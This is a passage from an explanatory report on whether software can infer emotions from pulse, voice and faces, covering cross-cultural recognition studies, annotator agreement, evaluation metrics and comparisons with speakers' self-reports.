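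The classifier was right in 76 of 241 cases, or 31.5 percent. Random guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time if the six categories were equally common, but 75 of the cases were anger, so a program that always answered "anger" would have been right 75 times. The classifier recognised 46 of the 75 anger cases but only 4 of the 37 fear cases, and it labelled 11 of the fear cases as anger.

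This test was rough because more than half of the measurements were missing. Most experiments record only a few signals, so the team had to estimate the rest. But averaging over a group removes much of the noise in one person's pulse, which should have helped the program if the emotions had common patterns.

Classifiers have done better on data from single experiments. In 2010 and 2013, two teams used the same films and music, and each found a combination of bodily signals that separated the emotions in its own sample. Siegel and colleagues point out that the two combinations did not match.

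An invented example shows how this can happen. Anna's heart beats 60 times a minute at rest and 70 when she is frightened. Ben's beats 80 times at rest and 90 when he is frightened. A program trained on recordings of both can learn that 70 means fear in a body like Anna's and that 80 means calm in a body like Ben's. It then scores perfectly on further recordings of Anna and Ben. But when Carla, whose resting rate is 70, is sitting calmly, the program classifies her as frightened.

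Researchers can make this mistake without noticing it. They often cut a one-minute recording into short pieces and assign the pieces at random to training and testing. Five pieces of Anna's fear recording might go into training and the sixth into the test. The sixth is nearly identical to its neighbours, so the program only has to recognise Anna on the same afternoon.

The remedy is to split the data by person. The researchers hold back every recording of some participants, train the program on the other participants, and test it only on the recordings they held back. They can repeat this until each participant has been in the test group. If accuracy is much lower than with a random split, the program was relying on features of particular people.

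Subtracting each person's resting rate would correct the mistake about Carla, but not every difference between people, since some people's hearts may slow at a sight that makes other people's race. Splitting the data by person also isn't enough if every participant watched the same frightening film, because the program may have learned to recognise a loud bang in the fourth minute. To check for this, researchers have to hold back whole films from training as well, or run the program on data from another laboratory.

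A classifier labels a case "anger" if it is closer to the anger pattern than to the others. According to Siegel and colleagues, every instance of anger could therefore be classified correctly without showing any of the changes in that pattern.

The same team thinks programs might learn to recognise one person's emotions from many recordings of them in different situations. This could suit somebody who wears a sensor for months, but it would not help a bank with a customer who phones twice a year.

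### What a voice carries

In speech, air from the lungs makes the vocal folds in the throat vibrate, and the mouth and throat shape the sound. Pitch depends on how fast the folds vibrate, very roughly 120 times a second for a man and 200 for a woman. Loudness depends largely on the pressure of the air from the lungs. Tempo is the speed of the syllables and the length of the pauses. Voice quality, which can be breathy, creaky or tense at the same pitch and loudness, depends mainly on how firmly the folds close. A tense voice has more of its energy in the higher frequencies.

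People in a state of high arousal breathe faster and tense more muscles, including the throat muscles. Their voices then tend to become higher, louder, faster and tenser. Tired or dejected people tend to speak in a lower, softer voice and more slowly, with longer pauses.

These cues reveal much less about whether the feeling is pleasant. A football supporter whose team has just scored and one whose team has just had a goal disallowed both shout at a high pitch and full volume. Someone who heard them through a wall, without the words, would know that something had happened but might not know which side had benefited. Some cues to valence are audible, such as a smile, which changes the shape of the mouth and which listeners can often hear. But they are subtler than the cues to arousal, and researchers generally find arousal easier to predict from sound alone. Emotions with the same level of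 arousal, such as anger and fear, are even harder to tell apart.

A speaker's words often make the emotion clear. "I've been waiting for three weeks" is recognizable as a complaint even when the speaker sounds bored. Software that analyzes a transcript as well as the sound may therefore do better, but that improvement would come from the words.

Like the pulse, the voice changes for reasons unrelated to emotion, and so do recordings of it. People speak louder in noisy places, and a person with a hearing loss may speak loudly all day. In the open air, moving twice as far from a microphone lowers the recorded level by about 6 decibels. Traditional telephone lines transmit only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, which cuts out the basic vibration of most speaking voices, so software has to work out the pitch from the overtones.

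A pitch of 180 hertz is high for many men and low for many women, so software needs a baseline for each speaker's normal voice. It could use the first few seconds of a call, but if the caller is already furious when the clerk picks up, the software will treat fury as that caller's normal state.

Variation does not by itself make inference impossible. Barrett and Lida mention in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields* that the "b" in "bad" differs acoustically from the "b" in "bed", though listeners hear the same sound. Speech recognition software handles this variation well, but its developers have the advantage that speakers and listeners nearly always agree on which word was said. Developers of emotion inference software often have no such agreement to train on.

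### Acted and spontaneous speech

Much research on the emotional voice has used actors, who say the same neutral sentence in an angry voice, then a sad one, then a happy one. This removes the effect of the words and produces equal numbers of clean recordings of each emotion. The German collection EMO-DB is an example.

Emotions are easier to identify in acted speech than in real calls. The speakers, like the actors who posed for photographs, have no reason to hide the emotion. They are told to express one emotion at a time, usually more strongly than most people would to a bank clerk. Most real callers are neither annoyed nor worried, and those who are often feel only mild annoyance or a mix of the two.

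The researchers may then keep only the clearest recordings. Suppose actors record 500 sentences and most listeners recognise the intended emotion in 350 of them. If the researchers discard the other 150, recognition in the finished collection looks nearly perfect, although professionals who were trying to be understood failed in 30 percent of their attempts.

The labels also differ. Acted collections are labelled with the emotion the actor was told to express, while collections of real calls are usually labelled with the emotion listeners heard. A program trained on acted speech may therefore do poorly on real calls.

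Spontaneous recordings have drawbacks too. Strong emotion is rare in them, people seldom report what they felt at the time, and the words vary along with the feeling. Researchers can induce emotions in the laboratory, record people talking and ask them what they feel, but the emotions are then mild. Acted speech is still useful for studying how people convey an emotion when they want to, though it can't show how often an angry customer sounds angry.

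### High and low arousal

High or low arousal is the most defensible inference from a person's heart, skin or voice, and even this requires favourable conditions. Participants must sit still in the same room, researchers must have recorded each of them at rest, and one known event must occur between the two measurements.

Even then, the effects are modest for individuals. Skin conductance responses rose by about half a standard deviation in the five emotions. If readings follow a normal distribution and most of the spread comes from differences between people, a randomly chosen emotional reading is higher than a randomly chosen resting reading about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Comparing each person with their own baseline can improve on this. As with smiles, the signal is more useful when averaged over many people, for instance to find which of two alarm sounds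 is more startling.

High arousal is not necessarily emotional. *Facial Expressions of Emotion* describes valence and arousal as features of every waking moment. A caller who speaks fast and loudly may be furious about a fee, delighted about a mortgage or late for a train.

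## Studies of how people in different cultures read the same faces and voices

Software usually learns from labels that human observers supply, so how much the observers agree matters. Psychologists have mostly studied this agreement with photographs of posed faces. The people photographed don't have to feel the emotions they show, which makes the experiments cheap and easy to repeat in many countries. These experiments supplied much of the early evidence for basic emotion theory.

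### Matching faces to a list of words

In the classic design, participants see a photograph of, say, a scowling person and pick the word that fits best from a short list of emotion words. In another version, they hear a story, perhaps about a boy whose dog has just died, and choose the photograph that fits best from two or three. Psychologists call both versions forced choice.

In 2002 Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady pooled 87 studies with more than 22,000 participants from over 20 cultures. All but four used forced choice, and only four used spontaneous expressions. The table shows Barrett and colleagues' summary of how often, in percent, observers chose the expected emotion.

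| Emotion | Faces from the observers' own culture | Faces from other cultures |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 93 | 88 |
| Surprise | 80 | 69 |
| Sadness | 79 | 68 |
| Disgust | 77 | 62 |
| Anger | 73 | 65 |
| Fear | 72 | 58 |

People did far better than chance even with foreign faces, since guessing among six words gives the right answer about 17 percent of the time. They did even better with faces from their own culture, for every emotion. This own-group advantage was smallest for happiness and largest for disgust.

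Researchers have found an own-group advantage for voices too. *Vocal communication across cultures* describes one explanation, the dialect theory, according to which people who mostly deal with each other develop small habits of expression, much as they develop an accent. The further away outsiders live, the harder they find these habits to interpret. The differences have limits, since a frown is unlikely ever to serve as a smile. The theory still lacks a direct test for voices because hardly anyone has measured how the sounds themselves differ between cultures.

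People on different continents can nevertheless agree about the emotion in a voice. *The expression of awe* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners in India and the United States judged short samples of speech from five countries. The speakers had been told to express particular emotions through their tone of voice. Listeners in both countries reliably identified 12 emotions, including awe. As in most face studies, though, the people being judged were trying to convey an emotion.

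### When observers choose their own words

Participants in a forced-choice experiment pick an emotion from a list, so they can't answer that the man in the photograph looks confused, or as if he has a stomach ache. They also tend to pick words they haven't used yet, which lets them work out some answers by elimination. Because happiness is usually the only pleasant emotion on the list, they can match it to a smile just by noticing that the smile looks pleasant.

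The list of words that participants choose from can even lead them to agree on the wrong answer. In 1993 James Russell changed the words on the list, and participants agreed that a frowning face showed fear and that a gasping face, the standard expression of fear, showed surprise.

Free labelling avoids these problems by letting participants use any word they like, but researchers then have to judge which answers count as synonyms. Ramprakash Srinivasan and Aleix Martinez showed people in several countries 35 facial configurations and asked them to name the emotion in their own language. For the faces closest to the six standard expressions, the share of participants' answers that matched the expected word or a synonym ranged from 25 percent for disgust to 49 percent for happiness. Participants called the gasping face fearful 35 percent of the time and surprised 19 percent of the time.

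Americans, at least, widely share stereotypes of the angry face and the sad face. In a free-labelling experiment by Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020), reported in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, 45 people in the United States gave the expected word or a synonym 73 percent of the time, not far below the forced-choice results. Srinivasan and Martinez's faces did not exactly match the standard expressions, which may account for some of their lower figures. An essay on Lisa Feldman Barrett's website claims that the evidence for universal expressions "dissolves" after slight changes to the experiments, which is too strong for Americans looking at the classic photographs.

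### The Himba, the Trobriand Islanders and the Hadza

Shared stereotypes could come from human nature or from films, advertisements and schoolbooks. To separate the two, researchers have looked for people with little exposure to Western pictures of emotion.

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Ekman, Friesen and the anthropologist Richard Sorenson worked with several such groups in New Guinea and Borneo. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026) recounts the best-known experiment. Ekman asked people in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised the poses, and the New Guineans recognised American ones. Many scientists concluded that at least six expressions were universal.

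The record of this work has gaps. Sorenson later wrote that when participants gave answers such as "she is just looking", the researchers asked them for an emotion word instead. Barrett and colleagues also found what seem to be the same Borneo results in two publications, one describing free labelling and the other forced choice. Ekman denied having used free labelling.

*Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (2023) describes two teams that independently set out to retest the universality claim in the 2010s. One, led by Maria Gendron, visited the Himba, who are herders and farmers in Namibia. In its 2014 study, 65 Himba and a group of Americans sorted photographs of faces into piles, so the researchers did not have to supply a list of words. Van Heijst and colleagues report that the Americans' piles matched the standard emotion categories better than the Himba's did. When the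 Himba described the faces, they more often named actions, such as laughing or looking.

Carlos Crivelli's team found that adolescents in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea consistently interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat from someone who intended to attack. An American would typically think the same person was frightened. If the islanders had been limited to a list of six emotion words, they could not have given their answer. Barrett and colleagues add that several other cultures, including the Maori, use this face as a threat in carvings and masks. *A Multidisciplinary Approach to Research in Small-Scale Societies* (2016) recommends that researchers join in a community's daily life before they study it, partly to learn what its members take for granted.

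Gendron and colleagues then tested the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who hunt and gather much of their food on a savannah like the one where early humans lived. If expressions evolved as signals in that setting, the Hadza should recognise them. Forty-three Hadza adults labelled six posed faces in their own words, in Hadzane or Swahili. The table compares their results with those of the 45 Americans, in percent.

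| Posed face | Expected answer | Hadza | Americans | Another common Hadza answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scowl | Anger | 67 | 69 | Grumbling or sulking (24) |
| Smile | Happiness | 44 | 78 | Laughing or smiling (58) |
| Wide eyes | Surprise | 15 | 76 | Happiness (15) |
| Pout | Sadness | 12 | 76 | Crying (42) |
| Wide-eyed gasp | Fear | 7 | 67 | Anger (21) |
| Wrinkled nose | Disgust | 0 | 69 | Anger (17) |

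On average the Hadza gave the expected answer 24 percent of the time. The two groups agreed on the scowl, but that answer was less specific for the Hadza, who also used their word for anger for several other faces.

Vocabulary may explain some of the gap. Gendron and colleagues counted only 21 clear references to mental states in a dictionary of Hadzane, while English has hundreds of words for emotions alone. The 24 percent also depends on how the researchers scored descriptions of behaviour. If "crying" counted as sadness, agreement about the pout would rise to between 42 and 54 percent. The researchers object that naming an action doesn't imply naming a feeling behind it, and some Hadza participants also described the wrinkled nose as crying.

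A forced-choice experiment with 54 Hadza adults got around the vocabulary problem. Participants heard a story and chose between two faces. When one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant, and both were equally activated, 43 of 48 participants did better than chance. When the two faces were alike in both respects, as with anger and fear, only 28 of 48 did. The Hadza could therefore tell pleasant from unpleasant faces quite easily, but many had trouble telling one unpleasant emotion from another. (Barrett and colleagues' review, which appeared before this paper, states that the Hadza beat chance only when valence could help them. In the published results, they beat chance on average in every condition.)

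Gendron and colleagues counted eleven studies in small-scale societies since 2008. Four supported universal recognition, and three of those four used forced choice. Most of the others found substantial variation. Barrett co-wrote the Hadza paper, but Hadza and American answers differ so much that scoring influenced by her theory could hardly explain the difference alone.

### Six million videos

Large studies by machine-learning researchers give more support to the other side. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2020), Cowen and Keltner worked with four Google employees to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. Google backed the research, and Cowen was a visiting researcher there.

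The team first needed a program that could classify faces. English-speaking raters in India watched 186,744 YouTube clips, each one to three seconds long, and ticked labels such as "amusement", "awe" or "pain". Cowen and Prasad (2021), in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, explain that the raters received no training or definitions, because the aim was to capture how an average person would perceive an expression. The team then trained a neural network to predict these labels from the moving face and kept the 16 labels it predicted best.

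Another network assigned each video to situations such as weddings, weightlifting or fireworks. The researchers calculated how strongly each expression was associated with each situation in each of 12 world regions. Faces that the first network labelled as triumph were associated with sport, for example, and those it labelled as awe with fireworks. The second network might have used the faces to recognise the situation, so the team repeated the analysis on three million other videos, taking the situation only from titles and descriptions. The results were similar but slightly weaker.

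The headline result was that the associations between facial expressions and situations were 70 percent preserved across regions. In a University of California press release, Yasmin Anwar misleadingly describes this as people from different cultures sharing about 70 percent of the facial expressions they use in response to various situations. The calculation can be pictured as a table for each region, with a row for each expression, a column for each situation and a correlation in each cell. The researchers measured how similar the tables were, and the tables could be identical even if every correlation were tiny. If awe faces were only slightly more common at fireworks than elsewhere, and equally so in Brazil and India, the pattern would be perfectly preserved even though most people at fireworks made some other face.

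Neighbouring regions had more similar tables than distant ones, which fits the dialect theory.

Barrett wrote a commentary that appeared with the paper. She told Scientific American, in *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, that the use of video and context was "absolutely a step forward" but warned that the raters' beliefs could enter the model. The raters all came from one culture and had to choose from emotion words, such as "anger", rather than descriptions, such as "scowl". Barrett thinks it is too early to use such results to judge people.

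Her objection matters less for the cross-cultural comparison than for the meaning of the labels. The network applied the same rules to videos everywhere, so it could have detected similar behaviour across regions even if the labels had been numbers. But the label "triumph" describes what the raters in India saw in a pattern. It is not evidence that people in Venezuela see triumph there, or that the person in the video felt triumphant. Cowen agreed, telling Scientific American that researchers "don't know what somebody's feeling" from facial movements. He said the same expression at a sports event might go with a better or worse feeling in one culture than in another.

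### Copying faces in six countries

For *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), Brooks, Kim and colleagues collected judgments in each culture instead of relying on one group of raters. Brooks and several co-authors, including Cowen, worked at Hume AI, which develops software for measuring emotional expression and so has a commercial interest in the result.

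The researchers recruited 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. Each participant looked at photographs from a set of 4,659, copied the expressions in front of a webcam and judged what the person in the picture seemed to be feeling. They chose from 48 emotions and mental states and rated each choice from 0 to 100. Another 7,957 people rated copies made by participants from their own country.

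Copying separated the expression from the person who first made it. Observers looking at an original photograph of an elderly man in a suit might judge his age and clothes as well as his face. When dozens of people of different ages and both sexes copy the same expression at their own computers, only the expression stays the same. The team trained a neural network to predict the average ratings in each country from the copies. They gave it no translations, so it could match the Spanish *enojo* with "anger" only if people used the two words for the same faces.

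The analysis found 28 dimensions of facial expression that had a reliable meaning in at least one country. Twenty-one of these, including anger, fear, disgust, boredom and pain, had very similar meanings in all six countries, although the result in Ethiopia was not statistically significant for five of them. Other expressions varied in meaning. For example, people in three countries associated one expression with awkwardness, while people in Ethiopia associated it with determination and people in Venezuela with craving. Overall, 63 percent of the meaning was preserved across countries. The remaining 37 percent includes the effects of translation problems and sampling error as well as cultural differences.

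This is good evidence that people in very different countries read many expressions in similar ways. It also shows that the classic list of six emotions is too short. But the participants came mostly from online work platforms, survey companies and email lists, and they all had a webcam. They had probably seen far more foreign films and photographs than the Hadza have. Brooks and colleagues' results and the field studies can therefore both be right, and neither establishes whether people share these readings because they inherited them or because they have seen similar pictures.

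### Agreement and felt emotion

People can agree on what a gesture means even if it isn't a good guide to what anyone feels. If a mime rubs both fists in his eyes, people in many countries would understand that he is pretending to cry, but few adults cry like that, and the mime may be cheerful.

The same goes for posed photographs. Brooks and colleagues state that they studied what faces convey to the people looking at them, not which facial movements are definite evidence of an emotion.

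Some universalists, including Azim Shariff and Jessica Tracy, have a reasonable reply. They propose that making and reading expressions evolved together as a single signalling system. If so, worldwide agreement about faces would be indirect evidence that the faces do reflect emotions, since the ability to read a signal would have been useless if nobody sent it. But experiments that induce emotions test the link between emotions and expressions directly, and they find it weak for most emotions. The photographs in the early studies also inflate the agreement, because researchers selected a small number of exaggerated poses from thousands, and people agree less about spontaneous faces.

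In Le Mau and colleagues' study, about half of the actors' scowls came from scenarios that evoked something other than anger. Observers who called every scowl angry would therefore agree with each other completely but be wrong about roughly half of the scowls.

Researchers can get closer to felt emotion by asking people what they felt when they made a face. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) did this for 45,231 facial reactions to short videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people reported feeling. Many movements differed in intensity between Japan and the West but accompanied similar experiences. The results support a shared link between faces and feelings across these cultures, but the paper also describes "massive individual differences" in experience, so the results do not establish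 that a program could read a particular viewer's emotions.

### The same face in different situations

Outside the laboratory, people rarely see a face on its own. In experiments from 1996, James Carroll and James Russell showed participants photographs of faces and told them stories about the people pictured. After a story about danger, participants were more likely to see fear in a scowl. With other stories, they saw determination or puzzlement in a scowl, and pain in a gasping face.

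Le Mau and colleagues tested this with their actors' photographs. Some volunteers judged the faces alone, and others judged them together with the scenarios the actors had been playing. The technology news site TNW reports that the two groups' judgments did not reliably match.

Context can also change how people respond to a face, even when nobody asks them to name an emotion. In one experiment, participants played a game in which they and a computer-generated character could each cooperate or compete. The character always copied the player's previous move. Participants cooperated less when it smiled after competing than when it smiled after cooperating, presumably because the smile looked gloating after competition and friendly after cooperation.

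Some kinds of context have less influence. In a 2016 study, researchers showed participants faces on bodies that suggested a different emotion, such as a scowling face on a person holding a dirty nappy. Children aged 4, 8 and 12 looked back and forth between face and body, but adults looked at the face and judged it independently of the body. Knowing what has happened to someone may influence adults more than seeing the person's posture.

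These effects make it harder to create training data. If annotators watch a whole video of a funeral, the coffin beside a woman may influence how they label her expression. A developer who then crops the video to her face trains the program to predict those labels from only part of what the annotators saw. If the annotators see only the cropped face, their labels better match the program's input, but may differ from what anyone at the funeral would have said.

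## Tests of the software against labelled data

Developers test emotion inference software by running it on recordings left out of its training and counting how often its output matches the labels. The result is usually a single number, such as 85 percent accuracy. What that number measures depends on where the labels came from, but suppliers quote it as a measure of how well the software reads emotion.

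Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) reports that in 2005 emotion recognition software scored the Mona Lisa as 83 percent happy, 9 percent disgusted, 6 percent fearful and 2 percent angry. The figures add up to 100 because the software divided its whole score among the emotions on its list. Nobody can check them, because nobody knows what the sitter felt.

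### Whose labels the software has to match

If the labels record what actors were told to express, a score of 80 percent means the software picked the instructed emotion for four recordings in five. If annotators supplied the labels, the score measures how often the software picked the emotion they saw or heard. Testing whether software can identify what people feel requires labels based on their own reports, which are rare. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, know of only two audio collections in which speakers rated their own emotions on scales.

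*The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025) gives practical reasons why researchers prefer annotators to self-reports. Hiring annotators is easier than collecting self-reports, and several can label the same moment, which evens out individual quirks. They also judge from outward behaviour, as the software does.

That last reason makes sense to an engineer, but it means the annotators and the software miss the same emotions. Both would label the furious but polite customer "neutral", and the test would count the software's answer as correct.

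### One system, several scores

Suppose a call centre has 1,000 callers, 50 of whom are angry. Its system catches 80 percent of the angry callers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It therefore flags 40 angry callers and 95 others, so about 30 percent of its flags are right. The supplier could truthfully describe this system in several ways.

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
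| Accuracy | Callers of either kind whom the system classified correctly | 89.5 percent |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the success rates for angry and other callers | 85 percent |
| Recall | Angry callers whom the system flagged | 80 percent |
| Precision | Flagged callers who were angry | 30 percent |
| F1 for anger | A combination of recall and precision that is low if either is low | 0.43 |

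A program that never flagged anyone would be 95 percent accurate here, because 950 of the 1,000 callers aren't angry. Accuracy alone can therefore make a useless program look better than one that finds most of the angry callers.

The mix of recordings in the test matters just as much, because a larger share of flags is correct when more callers are angry. Researchers often build collections with similar numbers of recordings for each emotion. If half the callers in a test were angry, 89 percent of this system's flags would be correct. The supplier could honestly quote that figure, even though seven in ten flags at the call centre would be wrong.

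Many papers report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for all the categories, so that a common category doesn't dominate the result. For the call centre it would be 0.69. *Modelling the Interplay of Eye-Tracking Temporal Dynamics and Personality for Emotion Detection* (2025) separates perceived from felt emotion unusually clearly. People watched videos of actors, and the software used the viewers' eye movements and personality to predict both the emotion they saw in the actor and the emotion they felt. It reached a macro F1 of 0.77 for whether the emotion they saw was pleasant or unpleasant, but what they felt was harder to predict.

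The researchers had also given the software the emotion that the actor was meant to express. A simple program given only this information did well at predicting what viewers perceived. Software in a call centre would not know what emotion the caller intends to convey, so the score is weak evidence of how well the method would work there.

### How far annotators agree

Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement between annotators, is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from labels with an alpha below about 0.67.

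For *EMONET-FACE*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) hired 13 people with psychology degrees and gave them detailed guidelines. Four of them rated each of 2,500 pictures of faces, scoring 40 emotions and states from 0 to 7. The average alpha was 0.19. It was highest for elation (0.58), amusement (0.56) and anger (0.46), and slightly below zero for interest, concentration and contemplation.

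The paper calls this moderate agreement, which is generous, and attributes most of the disagreement to ambiguous pictures rather than careless experts. That is plausible, since the same experts agreed fairly well about elation, but a call centre's recordings would be ambiguous too.

A list of 40 emotions also makes disagreement more likely. *Granularity paradox*, a study of how the choice of emotion list affects the labels that OpenAI's GPT-5 assigns, cites research showing that annotators agree less when the list is longer and the boundaries between emotions are vaguer. A short list raises agreement partly by hiding differences in judgement, as in the forced-choice experiments.

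The list also affects how many people seem angry. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), which examines emotion AI on African American Vernacular English, merged more than forty fine-grained emotions from several theories into seven categories plus "neutral". Those theories disagree about disgust, which the psychologist Gerrod Parrott classes as a kind of anger and Ekman as a separate emotion. A disgusted message therefore counts as angry under Parrott's scheme but not under Ekman's.

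Some developers deal with disagreement by discarding the disputed cases. To train their software, Schuhmann and colleagues took 19,999 further pictures and asked experts whether each one showed a particular emotion. Only pictures that one expert had confirmed went on to the next. After two rounds 11,018 remained, and the third expert confirmed 82 percent of those, leaving about 9,100. This is a sensible way to teach a program what a clear case looks like, but a test that used only clear cases would leave out more than half of the pictures the program would have to classify.

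### Human-level scores on artificial faces

Schuhmann and colleagues then trained their own software and compared it with the experts on the 2,500 pictures. It agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, and the small difference was not statistically significant. The paper calls this human-expert-level performance. But the experts' average agreement was only 0.20 on weighted kappa, a measure for pairs of raters that also runs from 0 for chance to 1. Software can match that level of agreement and still give a very different answer from any particular expert.

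The commercial face model from Hume AI, the company behind the six-country study of copied expressions, agreed only slightly with the experts. The comparison favoured Schuhmann and colleagues' software, because they had trained it on the same kind of picture and the same list of emotions as the test used.

They also tested general-purpose multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, including versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave each model the pictures with two forms of instruction. Gemini's answers agreed moderately with the experts' in some settings, while several other models did little better than random guessing. GPT-4o refused to answer one form of the instructions, and only two versions of Gemini gave usable answers to both.

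These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the companies have since released much stronger ones, so the ranking is out of date. A newer model may well match the experts' opinions better, but the experts disagree with one another.

Image-generating programs made the faces in this test from descriptions such as a 70-year-old woman "who seems to experience triumph". This let the researchers balance age, gender and 14 ethnic backgrounds, whereas collections taken from the web consist mostly of white people. It also avoided using anybody's photograph without permission. But a generated face has no felt emotion behind it, so tests on these pictures cannot show whether software detects felt emotion. Image generators also learn from captioned pictures, so they are likely to draw the stereotyped expression of an emotion, much as people do when they pose.

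Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to real photographs. They also warn that software may imitate human judgments without understanding the emotion behind the expression.

### Tests against what speakers say they felt

Participants in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* labelled the emotions in their own messages to customer service, and outside annotators then labelled the same messages. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* reports an average alpha of 0.21 for agreement between the participants and the annotators. The annotators often disagreed with the participants about the emotion, even though they had every word the participants wrote.

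El-Tawil and colleagues tested how much this gap matters for software. They trained several programs on part of a collection of 151,654 podcast clips, using listeners' ratings of how activated and how pleasant the speaker sounded. They then ran the programs on the two collections in which speakers had rated themselves.

In the MuSE dataset, people spoke for about two minutes and rated their arousal and valence straight afterwards. In IEMOCAP, actors performed conversations and later rated their own emotions while watching the recordings. Both datasets also include ratings from outside observers.

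The researchers scored agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also falls if one set is consistently higher than the other. The table gives the results for WavLM, the speech encoder described earlier, which uses only sound.

| Collection and scale | Observers and speakers | Software and observers | Software and speakers |
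|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, arousal | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| IEMOCAP, arousal | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

On the MuSE dataset, the software judged fairly well how activated people sounded to others, but its judgments were unrelated to how activated the speakers said they felt. The observers' ratings were also unrelated to what the speakers reported, so better software trained on those ratings would not have helped.

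This seems to conflict with the conclusion that arousal is the easiest thing to infer from a voice. The experiments behind that conclusion compared people with their own resting state before and after a known event. El-Tawil and colleagues' software had no such baseline, so it may have been unable to distinguish a naturally lively speaker from an excited one. Self-reports of arousal may also be inaccurate, because somebody with a racing heart can honestly report feeling calm. In either case, a company whose software labels a voice "highly activated" has learned only how the person sounds.

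The figures for MuSE might be low because the speakers rated a whole monologue once, while the observers rated clips of about 12 seconds. The researchers therefore averaged the observers' ratings over each monologue. Agreement on valence rose slightly, to 0.35, but agreement on arousal fell to −0.18.

Software does better on IEMOCAP partly because it is an easier test. The actors were expressing emotions for an audience, and they rated themselves while watching a recording, which put them in much the same position as the observers. On valence, actors and observers agreed with each other much more than with the software, so the software has room to improve there.

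To see whether training on self-reports would help, El-Tawil and colleagues gave their programs additional training on the actors' ratings of themselves and then tested them on MuSE. The speech program got worse, with its score for valence falling from 0.26 to 0.04. Of two programs that worked from transcripts, one improved slightly, from 0.32 to 0.34, and the other got worse. Actors' reports about a performance evidently aren't a good substitute for ordinary speakers' reports about themselves.

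The best results came from the words of the most personal speech. The researchers used gpt-oss-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, to score each passage from 1 to 5 for how much its content mattered to the speaker. Real events in the speaker's life scored higher than hypothetical or distant ones. The same model then estimated the speaker's valence from the transcript. For the most personal passages, its agreement with the speakers' own ratings was 0.8 on MuSE and 0.7 on IEMOCAP. For the least personal, it was near zero on MuSE and about 0.25 on IEMOCAP.

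People seem to make it fairly clear whether a feeling is good or bad when they talk about something that matters to them. A company could use this by not labelling impersonal speech. This is the most encouraging result in this literature, but it needs repeating, because the same model picked out the personal passages and made the predictions. It could have rated passages as personal because it found them easy to interpret. This is less likely because two programs built on other text models did nearly as well on the most personal MuSE passages. However, MuSE has only 273 monologues, an average of about 55 for each level of importance.

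### Uncertainty that more annotators can and cannot remove

Developers often try to resolve disagreement among annotators by hiring more of them. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, separates the uncertainty this removes from the uncertainty that remains.

In Inoshita's example, five people labelled a message, and two chose "confused", two "disappointed" and one "neutral". Perhaps most people would call the message disappointed and these five happened to split, in which case asking 500 more would reveal the majority view. Or people in general may be divided, and 500 more would be too. Five votes can't show which is true, especially if the list has more than twenty emotions and most received no votes.

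Inoshita defines the meaning of a message as the share of all possible annotators who would choose each label under fixed instructions. If θ₁, θ₂ and so on are these shares, one measure of how divided people are is the Gini–Simpson index:

D = 1 − (θ₁² + θ₂² + …)

This is the chance that two randomly chosen annotators disagree. It is 0 if everybody chooses the same label and 0.5 if people are split evenly between two. Inoshita uses Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions, to prove that calculating D from a small group of annotators gives too low a figure on average. With n annotators, the average result is:

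(1 − 1/n) × D

With five annotators and an evenly split public, the average estimate is therefore 0.4 instead of 0.5. A researcher can correct this for the Gini–Simpson index by multiplying the estimate by n/(n − 1), but the estimate for a single recording can still be wrong. If half of all people hear anger in a recording and half hear worry, five annotators will all give the same answer about one time in 16, so the recording will get a unanimous label even though the public is evenly divided.

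The remaining disagreement also limits how well software can do. If 55 percent of people hear anger in a recording, no single label can match a randomly chosen annotator more than 55 percent of the time. This limit does not apply to a test that counts only the majority's answer. Software can then be highly confident, and correct, that most people would say "angry", although 45 percent would say something else. Inoshita concludes that high confidence is not evidence of a clear-cut emotion, but leaves to future work how often software is confident about recordings that really divide people.

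One remedy is to report the division. Schuhmann and colleagues suggest that software should estimate how likely each of several emotions is, so that a supervisor might see "anger 55, worry 45" instead of "angry".

The remaining uncertainty is permanent only for a given way of labelling. Annotators who hear a few seconds of a call may disagree about the customer's emotion, but they might agree after hearing that the customer had waited three weeks for a refund.

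Both kinds of uncertainty concern what observers would say. If a worried customer speaks loudly over a bad line, every listener may hear anger, and adding annotators would only confirm the mistake. Inoshita's framework has no term for this error, though Inoshita later argues that people should have the final say over what their own emotions mean. Only comparisons with self-reports, like those El-Tawil and colleagues made, can reveal the error.

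The error would make the call centre's flags less accurate than they look. Suppose the 50 "angry" callers are those who sound angry to listeners, and 30 of them feel angry, as do 30 of the other 950. If the system responds only to how people sound, about 27 of its 135 flags will be for callers who feel angry, or 20 percent instead of 30. It will also miss more than half of the 60 callers who feel angry.

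### Trends in groups and labels for individuals

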